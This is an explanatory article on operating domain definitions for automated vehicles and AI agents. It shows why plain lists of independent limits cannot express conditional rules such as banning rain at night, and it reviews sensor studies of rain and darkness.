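# Independent and conditional constraints in operating domain definitions for automated vehicles and AI agents

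## What is an operating domain definition?

An operating domain definition states the conditions under which an automated system may operate. The system can be a self-driving vehicle or software that sends emails and moves files on somebody's behalf. The people responsible for the system have concluded that it works acceptably under these conditions and not under others. A very short definition for a vehicle might limit it to motorways, dry weather and speeds up to 60 km/h.

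The three limits in that example are independent, so the top speed is 60 km/h regardless of the other conditions. Developers can also write limits that depend on each other, such as a lower top speed on a wet road.

### Automated driving systems and the ODD

Most of the vocabulary comes from road vehicles, and much of it from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. SAE International is an association of engineers that publishes technical standards for vehicles. J3016 defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. The driving task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road, reacting to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination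 or departure time.

J3016 has six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), and the term ADS covers only Levels 3 to 5. Adaptive cruise control belongs to Level 1. Automatic emergency braking is not on the scale because it intervenes only momentarily. A Level 5 system could drive everywhere, so limits on operating conditions matter mostly at Levels 3 and 4, where the system does all the driving but only in certain circumstances.

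SAE calls those circumstances the operational design domain (ODD). J3016 defines it as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system or feature thereof ...". SAE's examples include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. The definition includes "or feature thereof" because one car can have several automated features, such as one for motorways and one for parking, each with its own ODD.

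The word "designed" means that an ODD is a claim about what the developers built the system to handle. If a car happens to get through a snowstorm, snow is still outside its ODD unless the developers designed the car to handle it.

ODDs differ widely between systems. ASAM, a standards association for automation and measuring systems, contrasts two in its concept paper for OpenODD, a language for writing ODDs. A low-speed shuttle's ODD might cover fixed urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists. A motorway system's ODD might cover only four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions. Neither ODD contains the other, so it makes little sense to rank the two vehicles by capability.

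Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, quotes the SAE definition in full and finds it ambiguous because it leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined. Shakeri worries that engineering teams will interpret these terms differently and carry the confusion into later standards. The definition also lists several kinds of restriction but does not specify whether each applies independently or some apply only when others are present.

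A manufacturer needs a written ODD partly because regulators want evidence of safety. Under a new UN regulation on automated driving, manufacturers must show robust design through simulation, track testing and real-world trials, according to UN News (2026). Any such trial produces evidence about some range of conditions, and nobody can judge whether the trials covered that range until someone writes it down. The regulation is not yet in force. Under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

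### Taxonomy, definition and the conditions on the road

People use "ODD" loosely for several things that are worth keeping apart.

A taxonomy is an organised catalogue of attributes, where an attribute is one property of the operating conditions, such as rainfall, lighting or speed. It might list rainfall and the unit for measuring it, and any number of manufacturers can use the same taxonomy. A definition specifies the values that one system accepts, such as how much rain a particular vehicle may drive in. Neither determines the actual conditions on the road, such as whether it is raining at 4 mm/h.

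Shakeri argues that standards committees confuse the ODD with the operational domain, Shakeri's term for the surroundings in which vehicles generally drive, when they speak of an "ODD taxonomy". An ODD belongs to one vehicle system and changes whenever its developers alter the sensors or the design. A catalogue meant for all vehicles therefore describes the operational domain rather than any one vehicle's ODD. This criticism seems right, though the term "ODD taxonomy" is still in use.

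A small example from the same paper uses a taxonomy with two attributes: the type of road (motorway, regional or rural) and whether a pedestrian is present (yes or no). A combination has one value for each attribute, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 combinations. In general, if the possible values of the attributes form the sets D₁, D₂, … Dₙ, the operational domain is their product, D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ, which is the set of all combinations. If a developer's definition allows only motorways without pedestrians, it includes one of the six combinations.

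At any moment the vehicle is in exactly one combination. Suppose it is driving on a motorway with no pedestrians, and somebody climbs out of a broken-down car ahead. The combination changes from (motorway, no pedestrian) to (motorway, pedestrian), and the vehicle is now outside its ODD, although the taxonomy and the definition have not changed.

Shakeri's example has a third statement, a speed limit of 60 km/h. Because speed is continuous, the number of combinations becomes infinite, while the text still has only three short statements. Shakeri therefore distinguishes the ODD, a possibly infinite set of combinations, from the "ODD specification", the finite text that defines the set. For a vehicle, the operating domain definition is the ODD specification.

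The vehicle itself checks road conditions against the written definition while it drives. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), published by the British Standards Institution as PAS 1883, requires the ADS to monitor the attributes in its ODD. When their values are about to leave the permitted range, the system can bring the vehicle to a stable stop, continue in a degraded mode, or (at Level 3) ask a human to take over.

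*Road Vehicles* (2023), standard 34503 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), calls the conditions around a vehicle right now the "current operational domain" and the conditions of the place where an operator intends to use it the "target operational domain". A town's rainy nights are part of the target operational domain even if a given shuttle may not drive in them. ISO expects that no practical definition will cover everything that can occur in such a place, so it wants definitions to have objective boundaries and vehicles to have a fallback manoeuvre ready when they cross one.

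### What the vehicle taxonomies contain

PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 divide the attributes into the same three groups at the top level.

| Group | What belongs to it | Some of its attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things fixed in place | Type of road, road surface, junctions |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, particles in the air, light, data connections | Rainfall, illumination |
| Dynamic elements | Things that move, including the vehicle itself | Types of road user, the vehicle's own speed |

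ISO counts traffic lights and movable bridges as scenery because they stay in place, even though their state varies. The vehicle's own speed is an unusual attribute because the ADS controls it, unlike rain, so a system close to the edge of its domain can sometimes get back inside by slowing down.

The taxonomy also offers units and bands for many attributes. Khastgir gives rainfall in millimetres per hour and suggests calling it light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100 and a cloudburst above that. Daytime means more than 2,000 lux of ambient light and night means less than 1 lux. PAS 1883 puts dusk and dawn, which fall between these levels, in the same class as night.

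A definition that names only a general attribute includes everything under it. If it permits "rain" without giving a figure, the vehicle must be able to handle cloudbursts. Even a figure needs care because rainfall varies over seconds and over tens of metres, as Khastgir points out, so a vehicle may briefly meet much heavier rain than the average for the area.

PAS 1883 includes an operating domain definition from an off-road trial that the Capri project held at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The vehicles could use space shared with pedestrians, on sloping or level ground and on cracked or wet surfaces. They could run in wind up to 15 m/s, in light or moderate snow, and in rainfall up to 10 mm/h, which is in the heavy band. They could also run by day or night. The definition lists rain and night on separate lines and has no line for the two together.

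A definition also needs a default for anything it does not mention. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, a definition with no entry for road type allows every type of road. A stricter default would exclude some or all of them.

### Agents, tool calls and counterparties

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. It is usually built around a language model, a program that produces text. Text alone can't perform these actions, so developers connect the model to tools, such as programs that search a mailbox, open documents or send messages. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, with the tool's name and its arguments (the details the tool needs). Ordinary software then carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which continues from there.

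One such request is a tool call. "Send the March budget to the accountant" would be a call to the email tool with two arguments, a file and an address. The accountant is the counterparty, meaning the person, company or system that the agent's action reaches. A counterparty could also be a supplier's ordering system or another agent.

An AI agent's operating domain specifies which tools it may use, on which data, and with whom. An agent that handles invoices for a small firm might be allowed to read the firm's accounts, write to suppliers and make payments, but not to open personnel files. The tool, the class of data and the counterparty are attributes, just as rainfall and road type are for a car. A combination again has one value for each attribute, such as the email tool, an invoice and a supplier.

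The distinctions used for vehicles carry over fairly well to AI agents. The taxonomy corresponds to a catalogue of the available tools, data classes and kinds of counterparty. The definition corresponds to the permissions of one particular agent. Road conditions correspond to the tool call the agent is about to make, together with the current state of the file and the recipient.

Vehicles and agents differ more in how they leave their domains. A vehicle can end up outside its domain without doing anything, for example because it starts to rain, and it then has to get to safety. An agent leaves its domain mostly by acting, and the software that carries out its tool calls can check each call first and refuse it. But the check can fail if the software has too little information, a problem similar to that of Khastgir's rain gauges. A file name may not show that the file holds medical records,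 and an email address may not show who reads the mail.

### The shuttle that may not drive in rain at night

The developers of a small driverless shuttle might find in testing that it drives its fixed route well enough in daytime rain and on dry nights, but still not trust it on wet roads in the dark. They would then allow it to drive in rain or at night, but not in rain at night.

If rain and night are yes-or-no attributes, with thresholds like Khastgir's to settle borderline cases, there are four combinations. The developers want a definition that accepts a dry day, a rainy day and a dry night but rejects a rainy night. The obvious way to write it is to follow the layout of the Capri definition, with one line for rain and another for light, each with its own permitted values. Can those two lines be filled in separately so that the shuttle can run on rainy days and dry nights but not on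 rainy nights?

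## When can a plain list of limits not describe the intended domain?

The shuttle's developers want it to run on rainy days and dry nights, but not on rainy nights. Separate lines for weather and light can't describe that domain. The weather line must include rain to allow rainy days, and the light line must include night to allow dry nights, so a rainy night satisfies both. Changing the thresholds for rain or darkness would not help, because neither line refers to the other.

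### Why a list accepts every mixture

An independent list gives each attribute its own set of allowed values, from V₁ for the first attribute to Vₙ for the last. A combination of values satisfies the list when each value is in its attribute's set, so the list describes the Cartesian product V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₙ. Shakeri's operational domain is also a Cartesian product, but the list's product is built only from the allowed values.

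In a table with one attribute's values as rows and another's as columns, a product consists of all the cells where the chosen rows and columns cross. On a graph of two numerical attributes with one range each, the product is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes.

The default for things the definition leaves out does not affect whether a plain list can describe the domain. Under the permissive assumption, an attribute with no entry keeps all its values. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, take the opposite, restrictive approach, in which a definition includes only what it names. If each attribute has separate entries, both approaches give a product, meaning every combination of the allowed values, though the products differ in size. A definition that starts with everything and excludes single values, such as cloudbursts,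 also gives a product.

Statisticians call this property "variation independence", meaning that any possible value of one parameter can be combined with any possible value of another (*Marginal Models*, 2023). In the algebra of relations, *The Index and Core of a Relation* (2023) calls a set of pairs with this property a "rectangle".

### The replacement test

One list can describe a set of accepted combinations if and only if every accepted combination stays accepted when one attribute's value is replaced by that attribute's value in any other accepted combination.

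Every list passes. Both original combinations satisfy every line of the list. The replacement value came from one of them, so it satisfies the line for its attribute. The other values have not changed, so the new combination satisfies every line too.

For the other direction, suppose that a set S passes the test. Let Vᵢ be the set of values that attribute i takes in S. The list of these Vᵢ accepts everything in S, and we need to show that it accepts nothing else. Take any combination (v₁, v₂, …, vₙ) that the list accepts. Each vᵢ is the value of attribute i in some member cᵢ of S. Start with c₁, which already has v₁ in first place. Replace its second value with the one from c₂, then its third with the one from c₃, and so on up to cₙ. Each replacement gives a member of S because S passes the test, and the last one gives (v₁, v₂, …, vₙ). So the list accepts only members of S.

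The proof also gives a practical procedure, which is to list every value that each attribute takes in the intended domain. Any list that covers the domain must include at least these values, so if this list accepts an unwanted combination of values, every other list that covers the domain will accept it too.

No plain list of limits can describe the domain if swapping a single value between two permitted combinations produces one that the developers reject. The shuttle may run on a dry night or a rainy day. Replacing "dry" with "rainy" in the first combination gives a rainy night, which the developers reject.

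### What a list costs the shuttle

How much this matters depends on how often each combination occurs. Suppose the hours when a town wants its shuttle to run divide as follows (the figures are invented).

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 45% | 30% |
| Rain | 15% | 10% |

The conditional rule accepts 90% of the hours, which is everything except rainy nights. A plain list of limits can reject rainy nights only by excluding all rain or all nights. The developers therefore have two reasonable lists to choose from, plus one that accepts everything.

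| Definition | Wanted hours accepted | Unwanted hours accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rain or night, but not both | 90% | 0% |
| Day only, any weather | 60% | 0% |
| Dry only, day or night | 75% | 0% |
| Any weather, day or night | 90% | 10% |

"Dry only" is the better of the two safe lists, but it cancels the service on rainy days, when the shuttle drives well enough. In a desert town where it rains in 1% of hours, the same list would needlessly exclude less than 1% of hours, and the developers could reasonably use it. The list that accepts everything permits driving in conditions where the developers do not trust the vehicle, which occur in one hour in ten.

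In the invented figures, rain and darkness are statistically independent, so knowing that it is dark gives no information about whether it is raining. It rains in 25% of hours and is dark in 40%, and the table shows both in 10% of hours, which is 25% of 40%. The limits on rain and darkness still depend on each other because they are based on what the vehicle can handle, not on how often these conditions occur together.

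A developer can, however, ignore failures of the replacement test that produce only impossible combinations. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) presents a statistical model of operating conditions for testing obstacle detection on trains. One of the model's rules gives snow a probability of zero when the temperature is warm or hot. A list that permits both snow and hot weather also accepts the two together, but this does no harm if that combination never occurs.

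A combination of conditions is impossible only if it never occurs. Wiesbrock treats fog as more likely in the morning and evening than at midday, but the model can still allow for occasional fog under a high sun. If a vehicle can't handle fog when the sun is high, its definition needs a rule excluding that combination, even if it is rare.

### Bans, requirements and shifting limits

Two yes-or-no attributes have four combinations of values, and a domain can include or leave out each one, so there are 16 possible domains. A plain list of limits can describe ten of them, counting the empty domain. In the other six, the values allowed for one attribute depend on the value of the other. Four of these six leave out a single combination, and two leave out a pair of combinations that differ in both attributes. With three yes-or-no attributes, a plain list can describe only 28 of the 256 possible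 domains.

The table gives the three most useful patterns for two conditions, A and B.

| A | B | Combination ban: not (A and B) | Requirement rule: A implies B | Only together: A if and only if B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Yes | No | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| No | Yes | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| No | No | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

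The shuttle's rule is a combination ban, with rain as A and night as B. A requirement rule might let the shuttle drive at night only on lit streets. This excludes only night driving on unlit streets and does not restrict daytime driving on lit ones. The developers could equally write it as a ban on night driving on unlit streets because, with night as A and lighting as B, "A implies B" means the same as "not (A and not B)".

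When two settings each have two values, an "only together" rule excludes two of the four combinations. For example, an AI agent may be allowed to use the test version of a payment tool only on test data and the live version only on live data. A list that permits both versions and both kinds of data would also let the agent make real payments from made-up invoices. A list that stays inside the domain can keep only one of the two allowed combinations, whereas under a ban or a requirement rule the best such list keeps two of three.

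Requirement rules can also be unclear about what they apply to. Skoglund and colleagues, who write ODDs in Apple's configuration language Pkl, give the example that lanes must be wider than 2.6 m if trucks are present in the ODD. This could be a rule about the road at a given moment, so that a vehicle may use a 2.5 m lane as long as no truck is there. It could also be a rule about the text of the definition, so that any ODD that permits trucks must list only lane widths above 2.6 m. The finished definition would then be a plain list, and the vehicle could not use a 2.5 m lane even when no trucks are around. Their template seems closer to the second reading, since it requires a lane width between 2.7 and 3.2 m whatever the traffic.

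A shifting limit has the form x ≤ f(y), where the highest allowed value of x depends on y. Suppose a vehicle may drive at up to 60 km/h on a dry road and 40 km/h on a wet one. If we divide speed into two bands, up to 40 and above 40, the rule excludes one of the four combinations of speed and road condition, the higher band on a wet road. It is then a combination ban like the shuttle's. When y is continuous, the rule instead excludes everything above a line or curve. A plain list cannot describe a domain with a shifting limit, because a list requires the limit on x to be the same for every allowed value of y.

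*One Stack, Diverse Vehicles* (Nenchev, 2025) uses a speed-dependent limit in an ODD for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one in front. The speed can be anything from 1 to 130 km/h. The gap must be at least 5 m and at least the distance the car travels in 0.9 seconds, which is 5 m at 20 km/h and 32.5 m at 130 km/h. Both of these combinations are in the domain, but a 5 m gap at 130 km/h is not, so the replacement test fails. A plain list that stayed inside the domain and kept the full speed range would have to require a gap of at least 32.5 m at every speed, which would be nearly useless in a slow queue.

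*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two parameters, x₁ and x₂, are each at least 0 and add up to at most 2. On a graph, this domain is a triangle with an area of 2. A plain list of limits can only describe a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The largest such rectangle inside the triangle runs from 0 to 1 on both parameters and has an area of 1, so it leaves out half of the domain. The smallest one that contains the triangle runs from 0 to 2 on both and has an area of 4, so half of what it accepts is outside the domain.

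### A ban on three values at once

Some dependences do not show up in any pair of attributes. Suppose a system can handle any two of the yes-or-no conditions A, B and C but not all three, perhaps because each uses up one unit of a two-unit safety margin. The developers then accept seven of the eight combinations and reject only the one in which all three conditions are present.

A rule about only A and B cannot express this limit. To reject (yes, yes, yes), it would have to forbid A and B together, which would also reject (yes, yes, no), a combination the system can handle. The same is true of a rule about A and C or about B and C. Adding more pairwise rules does not help, because at least one of them would have to reject (yes, yes, yes), and it would also reject an acceptable combination.

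The gap can be much larger than one cell. Suppose a system accepts a combination of three conditions only when none or exactly two of them hold, so it rejects four of the eight combinations. For any two of the conditions, all four pairs of values still occur among the accepted combinations, so an engineer who checked the conditions two at a time would find nothing to restrict.

A version of the list test also works for pairwise rules. A pair of values is acceptable if it occurs in at least one accepted combination. Pairwise rules can describe the domain if and only if every combination made up entirely of acceptable pairs is itself accepted. In the example with one rejected combination, (yes, yes, yes) is rejected even though all three of its pairs are acceptable, so the domain needs a rule that mentions all three conditions.

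### Choosing different attributes

Whether a list is enough also depends on which attributes the taxonomy contains. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, define a domain for a system that uses a camera to help land aircraft. The aircraft must be inside an approach cone that narrows towards the runway. Measured in metres, the permitted distance to either side of the centreline shrinks from about 390 m at 3 nautical miles from the aiming point to about 10 m at 0.08 nautical miles.

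Cappi and colleagues, however, measure the sideways position as an angle, so the limit is 4° to either side at every distance. The system-level domain consists of six independent ranges: distance, this angle, a similar angle for height, and three angles for the aircraft's orientation. Measuring position by angle removes the dependence on distance, so the domain is an exact product of these ranges.

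The same idea only partly works for Nenchev's cruise control. If the taxonomy measures the gap in seconds, the 0.9-second limit is the same at every speed, but the 5 m minimum varies with speed. At 10 km/h, for example, it is 1.8 seconds. The developer could include the gap in both metres and seconds, each with its own minimum. The definition is then a list, and the vehicle can calculate the gap in seconds from its speed and the gap in metres.

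The shuttle's developers could do something similar by adding a yes-or-no attribute called "rain at night" and allowing only "no". This produces a list, but the new attribute restates the conditional rule, since somebody still has to define it in terms of rain and light. A shared taxonomy would also grow quickly if every developer added attributes for their own bans. The change from metres to degrees is more attractive because an angle is a natural way to describe an approach.

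### Formal definitions that allow dependence

Mathematical definitions of the ODD generally do not require it to be a product. In Shakeri's grammar for ODD specifications, a basic statement compares one attribute with a fixed value, such as a speed below 60 km/h, and a specification can negate statements or join them with "and". The motorway example is a list because it only uses "and" to join statements about separate attributes. But the grammar also permits the shuttle's rule, "not (rain and night)", and can express requirement rules in the same way. Shakeri leaves conditional statements to future work, although the grammar already seems able to express them.

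Christensen and colleagues write that Shakeri's representation cannot handle constraints that come from combinations of parameters. This criticism is fair for sloping limits like Nenchev's. A statement in Shakeri's grammar can compare speed with a fixed number but not with the gap to the car ahead, so a specification of finite length can only approximate the slope with a series of steps. The criticism is too harsh for yes-or-no attributes, since "and" and "not" are enough to write any truth table.

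Their own definition starts with a space of parameters, which they call the taxonomy, and adds conditions called predicates. Each predicate applies to the full combination of parameter values, so it can relate any number of parameters. For example, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 relates two. The domain is the set of points in the space that satisfy all the predicates.

Christensen and colleagues also call two ODDs similar if they generate the same set of outputs, apart from negligible sets of inputs. This would be a poor test of whether a list can replace a conditional definition. In their triangle example, the output x₁ + x₂ ranges from 0 to 2. The square where both inputs range from 0 to 1 gives the same range of outputs, so it counts as similar to the triangle even though it leaves out half of the triangle.

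The flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and airspeed at which an aircraft should function, is a familiar example of dependent limits in aviation. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) note that parameter ranges define a region and that the ODD is often only part of it. They call a combination of extreme values outside the ODD an "infeasible corner case". For a component used during takeoff, they list speeds up to 0.4 times the speed of sound and altitudes up to 15,000 feet, but they draw the domain as an irregular pentagon. The two ranges alone would give a rectangle, including at least one corner that the drawing leaves out.

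An experiment by Christensen and colleagues suggests that a simple shape can include many unwanted combinations. They used data for an aircraft collision avoidance system and treated one region as outside the domain. They then took the convex hull of points from the rest (the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains those points). The hull still contained 54.7% of held-out points from the excluded region. A list with one range per parameter would have included at least as many, because the box it describes has to contain the hull.

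The paper's own method, which builds up the domain from small regions around the recorded points, accepted 4.2% of the excluded points. Adding examples from the excluded region reduced this to 0.55%. The method also rejected many combinations it should have accepted. In a separate test on the full dataset for the same system, it accepted only about 59% of the test points that belonged in the domain.

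## Do the limits of real vehicles depend on one another?

A vehicle must be able to stop within the distance it can see. Darkness shortens the distance it can see, speed lengthens the distance it needs to stop, and rain does both. This is a physical reason for the limits of real vehicles to depend on one another, although few experiments have measured the combinations directly.

### Seeing and stopping

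The stopping distance is the distance the vehicle travels during the delay before its brakes act, plus the distance it travels while slowing down. If v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration, the stopping distance is d = vt + v²/(2a). A wet road lowers a because tyres grip it less. The table assumes a delay of 0.5 seconds and decelerations of 8 m/s² on a dry road and 5 m/s² on a wet one, which are round figures for illustration.

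| Speed | Dry road | Wet road | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 13.3 m | 17.9 m | 4.6 m |
| 80 km/h | 42.0 m | 60.5 m | 18.5 m |
| 130 km/h | 99.6 m | 148.5 m | 48.9 m |

The wet road adds less than 5 m to the stopping distance at 40 km/h and almost 49 m at 130 km/h, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

How far a vehicle can detect objects depends on its sensors. In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues tested one production camera and one radar on a track. (Euro NCAP is a European organisation that rates the safety of new cars.) At night, the camera detected targets less often and measured their distance and speed less accurately. Darkness did not affect the radar, which sends out its own radio waves.

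Rain affects all the common sensors to some degree. In *Investigation of ADAS/ADS Sensor and System Response to Rainfall Rate*, Cowan and Stowe tested cameras, radars and lidars in artificial rain on a test track in Virginia. At 40 mm/h, two types of camera lost at least 60% of their detection range. A third camera, with driver-assistance software, lost only 20%, and the radars lost about the same when detecting vehicles. Lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses, lost roughly 1% of their range for each mm/h of rain.

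In *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026), a virtual reality study of people crossing the road, rain both reduces visibility and changes how hard the vehicles can brake. These effects are simulation settings, not measurements of real trucks.

### When do two conditions interact?

In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Suppose a car can detect a pedestrian at 100 m on a dry day, 80 m on a rainy day and 70 m on a dry night (these figures are also invented). Rain shortens the detection range by 20 m and darkness shortens it by 30 m. If the losses add up, the range on a rainy night will be 50 m. If the range measured in a test is only 40 m, the joint loss of 60 m exceeds the sum of the separate losses, and rain and darkness interact.

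Losses can also multiply. In the same example, rain leaves 80% of the range and darkness leaves 70%, so together they should leave 56%, or 56 m. The interpretation of a test result can therefore depend on the calculation. A result of 53 m is more than the 50 m expected from addition, which would suggest that the effects of rain and darkness partly overlap, but less than the 56 m expected from multiplication, which would suggest that they make each other worse.

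Developers can write a limit without knowing how strongly rain and darkness interact. At 80 km/h the car needs 42 m to stop on a dry road and 60.5 m on a wet one. It can see far enough on rainy days and dry nights, but not on rainy nights, whether its range on a rainy night is 40, 50, 53 or 56 m. At that speed it therefore needs a ban on driving in rain at night, even if rain and darkness do not interact. At 40 km/h it needs only 17.9 m to stop on a wet road and can drive in all four conditions, even if the interaction is strong.

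A conditional limit can come from two ordinary losses that together use up the safety margin. To find out whether a vehicle needs one, its developers have to know how it performs when the conditions are combined, or have good reason to trust a prediction based on its performance in each condition separately.

### Tests of rain and darkness together

Li, Bamminger and colleagues (2023) ran the most complete experiment, in Austria, and reported it in *The Effect of Rainfall and Illumination on Automotive Sensors Detection Performance*. They drove a car with a camera, a radar and a lidar under an outdoor rain plant 100 m long. They used seven manoeuvres, such as following another car or having one cut in, at two speeds and with three repetitions. They tested dry conditions and rain of 25 mm/h, each by day and by night, with good artificial lighting at night.

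The main measure was the error in the sideways distance to other vehicles. The table summarizes the camera's error in three ways: the number of outliers (errors far from the usual range), the average error, and the spread of the middle half of the errors. The last two columns show the values expected on a rainy night if the separate changes from rain and night added up or multiplied.

| Camera error | Dry day | Rainy day | Dry night | Rainy night | If added | If multiplied |
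|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 140 | 173 | 217 | 265 | 250 | 268 |
| Average | 0.019 m | 0.010 m | 0.064 m | 0.088 m | 0.055 m | 0.034 m |
| Spread | 0.154 m | 0.201 m | 0.140 m | 0.171 m | 0.187 m | 0.183 m |

The results differ across the three rows. On rainy nights, the number of outliers is slightly above the first prediction and slightly below the second, the average error is worse than both, and the spread is better than both. Li and colleagues do not report a statistical test for an interaction. The number of outliers also depends on how many detections the camera made in each condition.

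The radar and lidar results are another reason for caution. The radar had 109 outliers on rainy days, 102 on dry nights and 196 on rainy nights, and the lidar's outliers followed a similar pattern. Neither sensor needs daylight, so something other than darkness may have differed during the rainy night runs, and it could have affected the camera too. The camera did produce the most outliers on rainy nights, but the experiment is weak evidence that rain and darkness make each other's effects worse.

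A Dutch field test seems at first to support the shuttle's rule exactly. For *Operational Design Domain Requirements for Improved Performance of Lane Assistance Systems*, Reddy, Farah and colleagues (2020) drove a Volkswagen with lane keeping and a Toyota with lane departure warning on public roads in North Holland. Both systems only assist a driver. The researchers filmed the dashboards, which show whether the car has detected both lane markings, one or none, and collected about 99,500 observations at speeds above 60 km/h.

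They then graded the conditions by how often the cars detected both markings. Daytime rain and dry, unlit nights were graded "high", while rainy, unlit nights were graded "medium". A definition that accepted only "high" conditions would allow rain and darkness separately but not together.

Daytime rain was mostly light, however, and almost all the heavy rain fell at night. If heavy rain was the problem, a limit on rainfall would be enough and the definition would not need to mention darkness. The statistical model has a separate category for each combination of weather and light but no measure of how hard it rained, so it cannot separate the effect of heavy rain from the effect of rain combined with darkness.

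Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, controlled the conditions better but left out one of the four combinations, a clear night. They recorded a car and a dummy pedestrian on the Virginia track on a clear day, on a rainy day, and on a rainy night both with and without streetlights. They ran five object detectors on the images and calculated the greatest distance at which each could detect its target reliably, averaged over stricter and looser definitions of "reliably". The results for the car, in metres, were as follows.

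| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night with streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| DyHead | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 37.1 |
| GLIP | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 |

The best detector on a clear day was the worst on a rainy night, so a test in good conditions is a poor guide to which detector to use in bad ones. But nobody can calculate the interaction between rain and darkness without a measurement from a clear night. Rain reduced Grounding DINO's range by only 6 m by day. If its range on a clear night were about 36 m, the reduction would be the same at night, and there would be no interaction on the additive scale. If its range on a clear night were 60 m, the reduction would be five times as large at night as by day.

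The absolute distances are weak evidence about vehicles on sale, because Jiang and colleagues used general-purpose detectors and did not train them for this track. The rain was also very heavy, though the paper gives its rate as 64 mm/h in one place and as 20 and 40 mm/h in another.

### Streetlights, clothing and speed

The evidence is clearer for other pairs of conditions than for rain and darkness. According to a summary of crash data by the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, cars with automatic emergency braking for pedestrians had 32% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians in daylight and 33% fewer under artificial light at dawn, dusk or night. On unlit roads at night, the system made no difference. A requirement rule that permits night driving only on lit streets reflects this pattern.

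The system also made no difference at 50 mph (80 km/h) or more. The summary reports the effects of lighting and speed separately, so it does not show whether driving slowly would restore the benefit on unlit roads.

Reddy and colleagues found the opposite for lane markings. Their two cars detected both markings more often on dark roads than on lit ones, which the researchers attribute to the strong contrast between the paint and the road at night. A rule that requires streetlights could therefore help a vehicle avoid pedestrians but make it slightly worse at staying in its lane. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, streetlights on a rainy night helped four of the five detectors find the car but made all five worse at finding the pedestrian. So developers would have to check a requirement rule against every task the vehicle performs.

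*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American Automobile Association (AAA), tested lighting and clothing together. AAA drove four recent cars at 40 km/h towards a dummy crossing the road, by day and by night. The dummy wore either ordinary clothes or the reflective clothing that road workers wear. By day, the reflective clothing did not worsen the cars' performance and sometimes improved it. At night, its effect ranged from better avoidance in some cars to a complete failure to detect the dummy in others.

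This is good evidence of an interaction because the experiment tested all four combinations, and the clothing was harmful only at night for at least one car. A definition cannot control what pedestrians wear, but it could exclude roadworks at night while allowing them by day. The test did not include rain.

AAA had earlier tested emergency braking in simulated rain at two speeds. *AAA research reveals that heavy rain often defeats ADAS functions* (Butcher, 2021) reports collisions in 17% of runs at 40 km/h. The rate was 33% at 56 km/h, according to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Speed alone could explain the difference. Showing that rain makes extra speed more dangerous would require subtracting the collision rates from dry runs at the same two speeds. AAA simulated the rain with a jet of water aimed at the cameras behind the windscreen, so the test mainly measured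 the effect of rain on visibility, not grip.

### Why so few studies can answer the question

Much recent work varies only one condition at a time. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compares detectors in clear, foggy, rainy and night-time conditions and finds them least stable at night. It treats "rain" and "night" as separate categories, so it cannot show how stable detectors are on rainy nights.

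*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a lidar study, excludes night scenes so that its clear and rainy scenes do not also differ in lighting. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of rain, but it gives no information about rainy nights. Perez and colleagues also added one complication at a time, and they did not test weather.

Consumer safety tests have a similar gap. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes how Euro NCAP has widened its tests. The tests for a car approaching another that brakes used to cover one combination of speeds and now cover eleven, along with seven points of impact. Testers can also add a complication, such as a small change in the other vehicle's speed or heading, but only one per scenario. For rain and fog, Euro NCAP relies on manufacturers'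 data.

Cost and repeatability explain much of this, since every added condition multiplies the number of test runs and natural rain varies from one run to the next. For 2029 and later, Euro NCAP hopes to assess large sets of combinations that include lighting and weather. Until then, a good rating is not evidence that a car can cope with rain at night.

### From sensor range to a written limit

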